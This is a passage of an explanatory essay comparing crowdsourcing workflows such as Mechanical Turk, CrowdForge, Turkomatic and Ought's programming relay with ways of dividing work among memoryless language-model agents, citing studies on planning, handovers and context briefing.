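# Crowdsourcing workflows as a precedent for memoryless language-model agents

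## Crowd workers, model instances and the two comparisons

A crowdsourcing workflow organizes many people to complete a large piece of work, with each person doing a small part. Most of the known designs date from around 2010, when researchers began to use online markets where strangers would do a short task for a few cents. These crowd workers stayed a few minutes and usually knew nothing about the wider job. Researchers still got edited documents and encyclopedia-style articles from them by dividing the work, writing instructions that made sense on their own, giving the same piece to several people, and paying other workers to check the results.

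People who build systems out of language models now face a similar problem. A program can start thousands of copies of a model at once, and each copy starts with no information about the job except the text it is given. Past crowdsourcing work is one source of advice on organizing these copies. The obvious alternative is the company, with its job titles, managers and standing teams.

### Mechanical Turk around 2010

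Amazon Mechanical Turk, the market behind most of this research, opened in 2005. Amazon named it after an 18th-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside. Ipeirotis, in *Analyzing the Amazon Mechanical Turk Marketplace* (2010), explains that the name fits because a program could post tasks to the market automatically and receive answers as if a computer had produced them. The person or program that posted the tasks was called the requester. The tasks were microtasks, self-contained jobs that took seconds to minutes, which Amazon calls human intelligence tasks (HITs). A worker might tag an image or decide whether two descriptions referred to the same product.

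Ipeirotis crawled the list of open tasks every hour from January 2009 to April 2010 and counted 6.7 million tasks from 9,436 requesters, with a total value of $529,259. The true volume was higher, because the crawler counted a task once even when the requester wanted answers from several workers. The average price was about eight cents a task, but 70% of tasks paid five cents or less, and a quarter paid one cent. A team at Carnegie Mellon University that scraped 13,449 groups of tasks in February 2010 found that the most common price was three cents. More involved jobs, such as transcribing audio clips, could pay a few dollars, according to *Who Are the Crowdworkers* (2010).

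About 0.1% of requesters accounted for more than 30% of the activity. The largest by value was CastingWords, a transcription business. Its process was already a small workflow in which some workers transcribed overlapping segments of a recording, others checked the transcripts, and software joined the pieces.

Nobody outside Amazon knew exactly how many workers there were. *Who Are the Crowdworkers* gives Amazon's figure as more than 400,000 registered workers, while the Carnegie Mellon team gives it as over 100,000. Ipeirotis surveyed workers in February 2010 for *The New Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (2010), paying ten cents a response. About 47% of respondents lived in the United States and 34% in India. Most spent a day or less each week on Mechanical Turk, completing 20 to 100 tasks and often earning under $20.

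*Ethics and Tactics of Professional Crowdwork* (2010) reports that 25% of Indian respondents and 13% of American ones said Mechanical Turk was their main source of income. For *The Future of Crowd Work* (2013), Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues questioned about a hundred workers who each had more than 500 approved tasks. Over their lifetimes on the platform, the Indians had done roughly 6,600 tasks on average and the Americans 9,000. A worker with that much experience started out knowing nothing about a given requester's project but a good deal about labeling images, and probably about which requesters to avoid.

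Crowd workers were poorly paid. Kittur and colleagues cite reports of an average of about $2 an hour, with no benefits or worker protections. Ipeirotis derives a figure of $4.80 an hour from a queueing model. Requesters posted a median of $1,040 worth of tasks a day, and workers completed a median of $1,155 worth. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from posting to completion is one divided by the gap between those two rates. A gap of $115 a day gives about 12.5 minutes for each dollar of work, or $4.80 an hour. But those minutes include the time a task spends waiting for someone to pick it up, so the figure is a weak guide to wages, and Ipeirotis calls the analysis an oversimplification.

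Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes turning to the market in 2015, when illness made working from home necessary, and rejects the suggestion that workers simply chose to accept low pay. Low pay also affected the workflow designs. A requester can afford five opinions on every item when each costs three cents, and much of what researchers learned about repeating and checking work depends on prices around that level.

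Amazon's *FAQs* carried a notice closing Mechanical Turk to new customers from July 30, 2026, and in August Amazon said it would shut the platform down permanently on September 30. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) notes that the company gave no specific reason, and that AI systems had been taking over some of the simple data tasks that people once did on the platform.

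### What a model instance is and what it keeps

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Training sets the numbers inside the model, and every later use runs on those same numbers. An instance is one running copy of the model with its own input text.

Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words about four characters long on average. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering via Declarative Crowdsourcing* (Parameswaran, Shankar and colleagues, 2024) explains that each model has a limit on how many tokens it can take in. The space within that limit is the context window. An agent is a model that a program allows to act through tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its context window typically holds standing instructions, the task, any documents the program supplies, the results of earlier actions, and whatever the instance has written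 so far.

A call to the model doesn't change its weights, and the next call starts only from the text the program sends. A chatbot appears to remember the beginning of a conversation because the software puts the earlier messages back into the input each time. An instance is memoryless in the sense that it keeps nothing from earlier tasks except what appears in its present input. Anything that carries over does so through a mechanism outside the model, such as a file of notes, a summary of earlier work at the top of the next input, or a memory tool, which is a store that the instance can write to and search.

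Many agents in use in 2026 have such mechanisms, so memorylessness is partly a design choice. The orchestrator, the program or model instance that divides the work among other instances, can give one instance the full record of a project and another a single paragraph. The paragraph costs less because providers charge by the token each time an instance reads its input. Parameswaran and colleagues noted that the models of 2023 ignored large parts of long prompts. An instance that checks a piece of work may also judge it more independently if its input leaves out the author's reasons for it.

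Even a good memory tool holds only what a person or model instance chose to write down. An employee who spends a month on a project also remembers things that nobody would think to record, such as which parts of the plan the client never really cared about.

### The crowd comparison and the firm comparison

Wu, Terry and Cai linked the two fields early in *AI Chains* (2021, published at CHI 2022). They defined chaining as breaking a complex task into steps that independent runs of a model can complete, with the output of each step serving as input to the next. They traced the idea to the pipelines and microtasks of crowdsourcing. In their running example, a chain rewrites blunt feedback on a presentation. One step extracts the separate problems, another suggests remedies for each, and the last composes a friendly paragraph from the results. In a study with 20 participants, people got better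 results with chains than with a single prompt about 82% of the time. Participants could also edit the intermediate results, so some of that gain may have come from their edits.

Parameswaran and colleagues proposed borrowing more from crowdsourcing. They treated models as "noisy human oracles" and turned to methods that database researchers had developed for error-prone crowds, in which the user states a goal and a budget and the system chooses the sequence of small tasks. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) then surveyed 107 papers, 68 on crowdsourcing and 39 on chains, to work out which crowdsourcing designs might also work for chains.

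These papers are the basis for the crowd comparison, the view that designers should organize model instances as requesters organized crowd workers. The argument is that the two kinds of worker pose the same problem. Both are available on demand and in large numbers, both make mistakes with confidence, and both know only what the instructions contain. Crowdsourcing researchers accepted those conditions and still got usable work by designing procedures in which other workers checked or voted on each result, so nobody had to trust any single worker. Kittur and colleagues were already comparing crowd workers to machines in 2013, when they described a crowd market as a loosely coupled distributed computing system with each worker in the place of a processor. On this view, a design meant for people treated as processors ought to suit actual programs at least as well.

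The firm comparison is the view that designers should organize instances as companies organize employees, with roles, managers and teams. Much professional work consists of parts that depend on one another and change as the job goes on, and Kittur and colleagues acknowledge that a single person may be unable to specify all the subtasks in advance. Companies handle this by keeping employees on, so that a manager who knows the aim can reassign work and colleagues who know its history can ask each other questions. Instances with memory tools can hold a role over time in much the same way, and role-based agent systems already give them titles such as programmer or reviewer. Supervision may be easier than in an office, because an orchestrator can log every action an instance takes, whereas requesters had little view of how a crowd worker reached an answer. A supporter of this view would add that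 requesters designed crowd workflows as they did because they could not get informed, committed workers for a few cents, so a designer who can supply the missing information has no reason to copy them.

The table compares typical cases of the three kinds of worker. The column for employees describes an ordinary salaried job.

| | Crowd workers | Employees | Model instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Retain skills and experience from earlier tasks; rarely know the wider job | Remember the project and the reasons behind past decisions | Keep nothing between calls except what a file, summary or memory tool carries |
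| Identity | Usually strangers to the requester | Known individuals with a position and a reputation | Copies of a model; any name or role comes from the input text |
| Shared history | Little or none with the requester or one another | Often months or years | The same training, but no common experience of the job unless they receive the same record |
| Motive | Payment per task, which rewards speed; for some, also fun or passing the time | Salary, job security, career and standing among colleagues | No wage; training and instructions shape the work |
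| Variety between workers | Wide | Wide, though hiring and training narrow it | Narrow between copies of one model; wider between different models |
| Cost of one more worker | A few cents for a typical task in 2010 | Recruitment, training and a salary | A charge per token, including the tokens of the instructions |
| Capacity for long tasks | Usually minutes per task, with little commitment beyond that | Months or years | Much longer in 2026 than in 2021; the context window limits a single call, and saved notes extend it |

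The row on variety shows a weakness in the crowd comparison. Five crowd workers who answer the same question have different backgrounds, while five copies of one model have the same training. A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses each token. At zero, it always picks the most probable token, so the same input should give the same output, and asking a second copy adds nothing. A higher setting produces varied answers, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that this randomness differs from human diversity and that designers have to build in variety more explicitly.

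Crowd workers and model instances also differ in motive. Parameswaran and colleagues observe that crowd workers are prone to satisficing, or answering fast without reading all the instructions so they can collect the payment and move on. A fair number of crowdsourcing techniques exist to catch this. An instance isn't paid, so it has no such reason to hurry. It can still do bad work, and they list invented facts as a fault more typical of models than of crowds. They also list trouble with basic arithmetic and logical reasoning, which was fair in 2023 but is badly out of date for the best models now. Motive complicates the comparison with a firm too, since companies rely heavily on promotion and dismissal to manage people, and neither has an obvious equivalent for an instance.

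Researchers also disagree about how sensitive crowd workers are to the wording of instructions. Parameswaran and colleagues hold that small changes in wording can have an outsized effect on models but not on crowd workers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues count this sensitivity as a similarity, citing research in which small changes altered crowd workers' responses too. If they are right, the skill of writing instructions for crowd workers is among the things more likely to carry over to models.

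Crowdsourcing procedures that look similar may have worked for different reasons, so each design needs its own evidence on which lessons transfer to model instances and which depended on the workers being human. Dividing a task may help any worker who can see only part of it, or it may have helped mainly because people tire and leave after a few minutes. Voting may work only if the voters make different mistakes, and test questions may help only if workers have a reason to cut corners.

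## Dividing a task and joining the parts: CrowdForge and Turkomatic

Before people can share a job, somebody has to divide it into parts. On Mechanical Turk the requester usually did this. Many jobs, such as labeling a thousand photographs, were already in parts, but an encyclopedia article has to be divided up. Around 2011, two research systems had crowd workers do some of the dividing. CrowdForge, from Carnegie Mellon University, fixed the order of the steps and let workers choose the parts, and it produced readable articles. Turkomatic, from the University of California, Berkeley, left the whole plan to the workers, and most of its runs failed. Language models now write plans for other instances to carry out, and this could work as it did in CrowdForge or fail as it did in most Turkomatic runs.

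### CrowdForge

In *CrowdForge*, Smus describes a design roughly inspired by MapReduce. Engineers at Google published MapReduce in 2004 as a method for processing large amounts of data on many computers at once. For example, a MapReduce program can count how often each word occurs in a million web pages. In the map step, each computer counts the words in its own batch of pages. The reduce step then adds together the counts for each word. The computers don't have to communicate while they count, because no page's count depends on any other page.

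CrowdForge replaces the computers with people and adds a partition step at the start, in which a worker divides the problem. A program can split a million pages into equal batches without understanding them, but choosing the sections of an article takes judgment. According to Smus, the transcription business CastingWords had needed people only for the map step, because software could split a recording at its natural breaks.

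The team first tried the design on an encyclopedia article about New York City. One worker wrote an outline, a list of headings such as "History" and "Geography". For each heading, several workers each submitted a single fact with a web address for its source. Another worker turned the facts into a paragraph, and the software joined the paragraphs in order to make the article. The software created the later tasks from the outline, so the designers didn't need to know the number of headings in advance.

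After the outline was written, the team split the work on each section into finding facts and writing, rather than asking one person to do both. They judged that researching and writing a paragraph was too much for a worker who expected to spend a minute or two. The split also drew facts from more people. But nothing prevented three workers from submitting the same fact, and nobody was assigned to read the whole article.

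They made five articles this way, each taking an average of 36 microtasks and costing an average of $3.26, about nine cents a task. For comparison, they paid eight workers $3.05 each to write the whole article alone. Fifteen other crowd workers then rated each article from 1 to 5 on its use of facts, its spelling and grammar, its structure, and how much they liked it. The group articles averaged 4.01 and the single-author articles 3.75. The entry on New York in the Simple English Wikipedia, an edition that uses basic vocabulary, scored 3.95. The group articles also varied less in quality than the single-author ones (p = .03).

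The difference between 4.01 and 3.75 is less certain than the team suggests. They report p = .05, but with thirteen articles their t statistic of 2.17 falls just short of the 2.20 needed for the usual threshold. The group articles were also much longer, averaging 658 words against 393, and the raters may have taken length for quality. All thirteen were about one very well-documented city. It does seem fair to conclude that dozens of strangers, each writing no more than a fragment, produced articles about as good as one stranger would write for the same money. The comparison doesn't show how good an article one person could have written with a real commitment to the job, since the individual writers were paid only $3.05 per article.

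The next job was a table to help a suburban family choose a car. One worker listed things the family would care about, such as safety, and another listed suitable cars. The two lists became the rows and columns of an empty table. Workers then looked up facts for each cell, and others condensed each cell's facts into a sentence. The table took 54 microtasks and cost $3.70. The team could not get a single worker to produce a similar table alone, although they offered more than they had paid the whole group.

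This is good evidence that dividing a job can make it possible on a market like Mechanical Turk. The workers were presumably able to compare cars, but they weren't willing to take on a long, tedious job for a stranger at that price. A model instance has no such reluctance, so this reason for dividing a job doesn't apply to it.

The last task, which the team thought might be beyond the method, was to turn a research paper from the journal *Science* into a popular news story. The paper reported an experiment on how social influence affects which songs become popular. Two professional journalists helped identify the parts of such a story, and the resulting workflow had 31 kinds of subtask, used 262 worker judgments and cost about $100.

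The team needed several attempts to find subtasks that workers could do. At first it gave workers the whole paper and asked for the single most important thing a general reader should know, which was too much. Workers did better when the team replaced the full paper with its abstract and added another paper's abstract and the opening a journalist had written for that other paper. A journalist, the *Science* paper's lead author, a graduate student and a member of the CrowdForge team then rated 16 openings and 8 descriptions of the research on a seven-point scale. Scores ranged from 1.25 to 6.25 for the openings and from 1.8 to 4.4 for the descriptions. The journalist was impressed that seven of the first ten openings contained the main point. None of the openings or descriptions mentioned the paper's other important finding, that it was very hard to predict which songs would succeed, though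 the paper's author remarked that many real reporters had missed it too.

So a crowd could do a fair amount of this work once researchers and journalists had spent time dividing it up, and the $100 doesn't include that time.

For one of the New York articles, a single worker wrote a poor outline, which affected every later step. The workers gathering facts saw only a heading, and those writing paragraphs saw only some facts, so nobody was well placed to object to the outline. The team later reduced this risk by having workers merge several outlines into one. But CrowdForge still needed a designer to lay out every stage, and it had no way to divide a part again during a job if that part turned out to be too big.

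### Turkomatic

Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann built Turkomatic to do without the designer. A requester typed a request in ordinary language, and crowd workers decided how to divide it, did the parts and put them together. The procedure is called price-divide-solve. In outline, it works like this:

```
complete(task):
    show the task and its price to a worker
    if the worker thinks the price is fair:
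        collect solutions from workers
        have other workers vote, and return the best solution
    otherwise:
        collect plans that divide the task into subtasks
        have other workers vote, and keep the best plan
        for each subtask in the plan:
            complete(subtask)
        ask a worker to merge the results, and return the merged answer
```

The procedure is recursive, so each subtask goes through it in turn. Suppose a requester who pays 20 cents a task wants a one-page guide to buying a used bicycle. A worker decides that 20 cents is too little for a page. Several workers propose ways to divide the job, and others vote for a plan with three parts: faults to look for, typical prices, and how to check that the bicycle isn't stolen. A worker thinks 20 cents is fair for the list of faults, so a few workers each write one and others vote for the best. The part on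 prices looks like too much work for 20 cents, so workers divide it into two subtasks, one for road bikes and one for mountain bikes. A worker then merges the two answers into a section on prices. Once the part about theft is also done, another worker merges the three sections into the guide.

Turkomatic's question about price is a clever way to decide how far to divide a task. A task was small enough when a worker was willing to do it for the money offered. The CrowdForge team had to find out by trial and error how much a worker would take on.

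Kulkarni and his colleagues ran Turkomatic without supervision on more than twenty kinds of request. Most of the runs failed, and the failures fell into a few types.

In Turkomatic, *derailment* happened when a worker misunderstood a task or wrote a confusing subtask, and later workers built on the mistake. A bad outline caused the same problem in CrowdForge, but in Turkomatic it could happen at every level of the plan.

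*Cycling* happened when workers kept dividing a task without making it any smaller. The procedure didn't require subtasks to be easier than the task they came from, so a worker who found a task unappealing could restate it as two or three equally large subtasks and leave those for someone else, who could do the same. One request to plan a road trip grew to 55 subtasks.

The third type was *starvation*, in which no worker would take a particular subtask. A worker could merge the results only after all of them were in, so one unattractive subtask could hold up the whole request.

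Having more workers vote on each plan didn't improve the plans when the team tried it. Voters preferred detailed plans, which have more steps that can fail. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and one failure spoils the result, a plan with 5 steps works about 77% of the time and a plan with 20 steps only 36%. A voter comparing the two sees only that the longer one looks more thorough. When most voters share this mistaken preference, adding voters makes the worse plan more likely to win.

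In a small follow-up, the team used expert workers in some runs, and in others had the requester watch the plan develop and correct it. The tasks that had failed earlier succeeded with either change. There were too few runs to show how much each change helped, and supervision returns to the requester some of the work that Turkomatic was meant to remove. Still, correcting an existing plan is much easier than writing one, and the follow-up suggests that the quality of the planners contributed heavily to the earlier failures.

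In the cases that worked best, people who understood the whole job arranged the steps, and anonymous workers carried them out. This limits the crowd comparison, because someone who copies crowdsourcing workflows for model instances still has to decide who arranges the steps.

### When a model writes the plan

*ROMA* (2026) presents nearly the same algorithm as Turkomatic's, with model instances as the workers. An Atomizer decides whether a task needs dividing. If it doesn't, an Executor does it. If it does, a Planner writes a set of subtasks and notes their dependencies, and the procedure repeats on each subtask. An Aggregator then checks the results and condenses them into an answer for the level above. ROMA replaces Turkomatic's question about price with one about whether the task is simple enough, and its basic loop omits the vote between rival plans.

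Using GLM-4.6, this system was 9.9% more accurate than Kimi-Researcher, an agent trained for research, on a test of answering questions from conflicting web pages. The two systems use different models as well as different designs, so we can't tell how much dividing the task contributed. The result does show that the recursive procedure can work with a capable enough planner.

Models can still get stuck the way Turkomatic's workers did. *LCM* (2026) describes how an agent may hand its entire task to a copy with identical instructions, which hands it on again, so that no copy ever does any work. The system it proposes allows such a handover only if the new agent receives a strictly smaller task, a condition that price-divide-solve lacked. A cruder solution is to limit how many times a task can be passed down.

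Endless loops have other causes, such as an agent that repeats a tool call because nothing makes it stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 of them, less than 1% of the projects. But a scan finds only the patterns it looks for, and it can't measure how often a fault causes trouble in use.

Starvation is the one failure with no close equivalent among language-model agents, because an instance takes the task it receives. A run can still stall, however. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter agents' work, found that 23 of 95 failed runs ended with no answer because the system had stalled, run out of budget or cut its output short.

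How finely a model will divide a job is hard to predict. Willison quotes a June 2025 account by the AI company Anthropic, whose early research agents started 50 subagents, or helper instances, for simple queries. Anthropic mainly changed the prompts to correct this sort of behavior. In other cases the model doesn't divide the job enough. *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026) describes an agent that was assigned to speed up a piece of low-level code and could start a partner, but never did. Several sessions in a row got stuck on the same bug, because no single session was long enough to both track it down and build the fix into the program. A supervisor then gave one agent only the bug and forbade a second agent to work on it. The first established that the approach was a dead end, and the second raised performance by 44%. This is a single case, but the supervisor acted much like a requester correcting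 a Turkomatic plan.

Using more agents doesn't reliably help, even when the task is divided well. *OrchBench* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models jobs already divided into 10 to 100 subtasks. The models assigned the subtasks to agents and specified which results each agent should pass to another, and a simulator calculated how well the plan would do. At every job size, the models used about six agents for every ten subtasks. Raising the maximum from 16 agents to 64 more than doubled the number of agents used but hardly changed the scores.

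The models also left out handovers, so an agent would have started work without a result it needed. With 10 subtasks, every model averaged fewer than 0.5 omissions per plan. With 100, the weakest model averaged almost 23 omissions per plan, and the strongest averaged almost none. With 1,000, Claude Opus 4.8 left out more than half of the necessary handovers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro left out none.

Ren and colleagues conclude that passing on the right information matters more than the number of agents. Their simulator partly guarantees this, because it halves the quality of any result that a plan fails to hand over. But the models made the omissions themselves. CrowdForge could not make this kind of error, because its software automatically passed every fact to the paragraph writer.

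A plan can also simply be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 20% of the failed runs of one system, CaptainAgent, the manager had given the group the wrong task from the start. More generally, in the typical failure, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. The error usually passed through about five recorded steps before it showed. This is another case of derailment, though these workers can in principle ask each other questions.

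By contrast, *Multi²* (2026) traces very few failures to the plan. The study tested a system in which one component sets subgoals and another carries them out, using household chores in a text-based simulation. Bad subgoals caused 2 of 54 failures on familiar kinds of chore and 4 of 68 on unfamiliar ones, and nearly all the other failures occurred in execution. These results can be reconciled with the earlier ones, because how much damage a planner does probably depends on how much planning the job requires. There are few sensible ways to plan a chore like heating a potato, whereas the manager of a research group can misread the question in many ways.

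It also depends on the model. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) found that stronger models write faulty plans much less often. The overall logic of the faulty plans was usually sound, and most faults were in the connections between steps, such as a step that expects an input under a different name from the one the previous step gives it. The study then took 51 faulty plans from GPT-3.5, a very old model by 2026, and had a much newer model act as a supervising user. When the supervisor had to find the faulty part and repair only that, it recovered almost none of the plans, because a typical plan had several interrelated faults. A requester may therefore be unable to save a bad plan with one targeted correction. Comments on the plan as a whole worked better, except on one kind of task where nothing worked.

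A plan is only useful if the agents follow it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) studied planning across three benchmarks. Agents that wrote a plan and then worked through it in the usual way kept to its structure in only 22% to 45% of runs. Using a separate program for each type of plan to enforce its structure solved this. Crowd workers could not depart from the plan in this way, because each worker saw one task at a time and the software decided what came next.

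Joining the parts may be harder for models than dividing the job. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) had ten models direct a pool of other models on eight kinds of task, from solving mathematics problems to writing long surveys of research. The directing model could not answer or use tools itself, so its score depended on how it organized the others. A separate model graded each stage and consistently gave lower grades to joining the results than to dividing or assigning the work. Writing the surveys and compiling large tables from the web caused the most trouble. CrowdForge avoided the hardest part of joining by writing about a subject whose sections could stand side by side without being connected.

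SwarmBench also includes a nearly fair comparison between a model directing the pool and the same model working alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 23.8 points across the eight tasks alone and 33.1 when it directed the pool, though it did better alone on two tasks, downloading batches of files and finding the causes of software failures. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with fewer. Starting more subagents doesn't always save time, because most of them may have to wait for the same result.

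Planners can improve with experience, as the expert workers in Turkomatic's follow-up would suggest. Gao and colleagues summarized a model's earlier runs as notes on useful procedures, small tricks and the strengths of each available subagent, then added the notes to the model's input. GPT-5.4's score on finding the causes of software failures rose from 10.0 to 16.4, and its score on long surveys rose from 48.2 to 54.7. The notes on the subagents' strengths helped most. A requester on Mechanical Turk could rarely have compiled such notes, because the workers were strangers who left after a few minutes.

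Developers have started to train models to plan. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K2.5, trained its orchestrator with a measure that penalizes work that only looks parallel, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trains a model to judge when to hand off part of a task, how to describe it and how to combine the results. Turkomatic had to rely on whichever crowd workers took its planning tasks. If this training works well, the failures of crowd-written plans will be a poor guide to what models can do.

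### A new plan for each request or a fixed one

CrowdForge used the same sequence of steps for every article, while Turkomatic made a new plan for every request. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches for language models in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (2026). They got the fixed plan from AFlow, which tries out many workflows on sample questions and keeps the best. They got the new plans from ScoreFlow, which trains a model to write a workflow for each question. They also ran the best fixed workflow five times on every question and counted the questions it got right at least once. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

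| Test | Fixed workflow, one run | New workflow for each question | Fixed workflow, right at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 90.3 | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 99.2 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 96.6 | 97.8 | 96.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 82.9 | 84.4 | 83.4 |

Making a new plan for each question raised the score by less than one and a half points at best and lowered it slightly on the programs. Wang and colleagues argue that much of the gain comes from chance variation between runs, since repeating a single workflow recovers a good part of it. But the last column favors the fixed workflow because it counts a question as solved if any of the five answers is right. Somebody would still have to identify the right answer, which is easy for a program that comes with tests and much harder for a question about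 a text.

AFlow's fixed workflows also took a lot of computation to find, between one million and a hundred million tokens on these tests. That makes sense for a company with thousands of similar requests to process, but very little sense for someone planning one road trip. The questions within each test are also so alike that one fixed plan is likely to fit all of them. The results give designers good reason not to plan afresh for routine work, but we can't learn much from them about the mixed requests on which Turkomatic failed.

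A middle course is to fix the overall pattern and have a planner fill it in, much as CrowdForge's workers filled in the outline. *APWA* (Rose, Laws and colleagues, 2026) does this, again using MapReduce. A manager instance looks at the data and divides the job into independent subtasks. It writes a single template, which software fills in for each record, so the manager can issue thousands of subtasks without describing each one. The workers never communicate. For jobs with several levels, such as summarizing the scenes, the acts and then the whole of a play, the manager looks at the results of each round before issuing the next round of subtasks.

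The team tested this on removing personal details from up to 4,096 records and on summarizing three literary works, the longest being Gibbon's *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*. APWA produced an output every time. For Gibbon, it ran more than 2,500 agents at once and finished in about five and a half minutes. Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs specialized agents one at a time, failed on every attempt at five of the six inputs and on 80% of attempts at the sixth. On Gibbon, one of its agents tried to page through the entire list of documents and read more than 6.5 million tokens before time ran out.

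MegaAgent, a system with a boss and teams of subordinates, failed in 60% to 80% of attempts. In one run it divided the job by role, with one agent to summarize scenes, another for acts and a third for the full text. The orchestrator ended the job before the scene agent, which was slow, had finished. MegaAgent ran on an older model than the others did, and Rose and colleagues had chosen tasks that split easily into independent parts, so the comparison between crowd-style and firm-style designs was far from neutral. Still, the run shows that dividing a job by title can leave one worker with nearly all of the work.

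Small inputs did not need this organization. A single call to the model summarized *Romeo and Juliet* about as well as APWA did, in 19 seconds instead of 157. With 512 records to clean, the single call was also faster but far less accurate, scoring 0.16 against APWA's 0.77. With 4,096 records, it failed to return anything.

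## What a worker without memory must be told

A good plan still fails if workers can't tell what their part is for. Turkomatic's crowd workers once received a request for a list of computer science department chairs and returned a list of chairs from IKEA. Anyone who knew the whole request would have understood the word. But a worker who joins partway through a job has only the text on the task page, and will take "chair" to mean furniture if nothing there suggests a university.

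The team responded by showing each worker the full tree of tasks, from the original request down to the smallest subtask, with the current step highlighted. This told workers what their step was for, but the extra context confused them in a new way. A worker with two minutes now had to read the whole plan, find one step in it and ignore the rest.

### How much context helps

In *Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks*, Salehi, Teevan and colleagues (2017) tried to find out which context is worth giving. Explaining a complex task to a stranger can take more work than the stranger saves, so they looked for ways to do it with little effort. The requester did a small structured task, such as stating the draft's biggest problem or highlighting the text that needed improvement, instead of writing a long explanation. The worker revising the draft then received the result.

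The team created 66 mediocre paragraphs and tried five of these methods on them, according to *Study 1*, 1cademy's reading notes on the paper. Stating the biggest problem took little effort and was valuable for early drafts. Highlighting was more useful later on, presumably because highlighting a sentence doesn't help much when the whole paragraph is on the wrong subject. Requesters who could comment freely often made small fixes and left the major problems unexplained, according to 1cademy's *Practical implications*. When a paragraph was already good, a little communication could even do harm. A worker may well take any comment as a sign that something has to change.

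1cademy's *Study 2* summarizes a second experiment, in which seven researchers gave feedback on seven of the paragraphs and rated how demanding the work was. The methods that took the most effort weren't always the most helpful. The sample is very small, but a requester could plausibly spend an hour on a briefing and still leave out the one fact the worker needed.

A sensible rule is to give the worker minimum sufficient context, meaning every fact that could change how the subtask should turn out and nothing else. A few words about universities would probably have prevented the list of furniture, without supplying the whole plan as the task tree did. The rule is hard to follow because requesters have to notice what the worker doesn't know. Someone who has been thinking about computer science departments all week easily forgets that "chair" can also mean a piece of furniture.

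### Programming in ten-minute turns

In late 2018, the research organization Ought tested an extreme form of handover. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes how 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematics and programming. The first player received only the problem. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the work took over the code and a shared document of notes. This continued until someone computed the correct answer, which the website could confirm.

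One of these programmers working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a problem. In relay, they started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of total work. The low count partly reflects how little work each problem received. The average was 72 minutes, and 15 of the problems never had more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare relay with solo work, and they conclude only that relay is probably less efficient when the players are inexperienced.

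The longest relay, on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, had 41 players and took nearly seven hours of work. The code kept a record of which digits a number had used, and one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. None of the players fixed the bug, because finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that.

One player describes opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading the problem and the notes sometimes took the full ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a specific job to do. In one problem, the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

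The long documents did so much damage because reading them used up the players' turns. If a turn lasts *T* minutes and catching up takes *c* minutes, then *n* players contribute *n*(*T* − *c*) minutes of new work. With ten-minute turns and six minutes of reading, 15 players spend 150 minutes and contribute 60 minutes of new work. If the reading takes all ten minutes, they contribute nothing, and adding players doesn't help. Notes also tend to grow as a relay goes on, so *c* rises and new work can stop altogether. Players began to mark their notes with square brackets and strikethroughs to show others what to skip, and some used their turns just to tidy the document.

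A model instance can read ten pages in seconds, so it rarely runs out of time to read. But it can run out of room in its context window, and it may overlook details in a long input.

The relay was an early test of *factored cognition*, the idea that many short, isolated pieces of work can answer a hard question. In its strict form, each piece has to make sense to someone who has never seen the question. A person could then help solve a physics problem without knowing it involved physics. In the relay, writing the test for prime numbers met this requirement, but finding the bug did not.

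The idea matters to AI safety researchers because of a proposal to build capable systems from weak ones that people have reason to trust. As one reader explains in the discussion of the relay, a model would first learn to imitate what a person does in a short time, since examples of ten minutes' work are much easier to collect than examples of ten years' work. Many copies would then cooperate on harder questions, a new model would learn to imitate the whole group, and the process would repeat. If hard problems don't divide into short pieces, these systems will be less capable than their rivals, and developers will have a strong incentive to build something else.

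The relay could not settle this because players could read the original problem and all the notes, which made them less isolated than the strict form requires. Goldhaber said in the same discussion that there wasn't much to conclude, because the low success rate might be due to the choice of problems, the teams or the software. Ought later tested whether people could judge an argument by checking its steps separately. Participants caught some of the invalid arguments but disagreed a lot about which steps were valid. Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

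EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* describes a test of GPT-3, a model from 2020, on arithmetic problems with one calculation nested inside another. When the model worked through the steps separately, it got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. When it had to answer directly, it got 15%, 4% and under 2%. Dividing the problems helped a great deal, but one wrong step still made the final answer wrong, and more deeply nested problems had more steps.

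Including too much information in notes can also do harm. The discussion of the relay cites *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, an experiment in which people improved their use of a tool and could pass only limited information to the next person. Passing on a theory of why something worked could make the next person do worse. The researchers speculated that receiving a theory led people to stop experimenting too soon. Other people's theories are probably among the first things to leave out of a briefing when the aim is a fresh idea or an independent judgment.

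### What model instances should share

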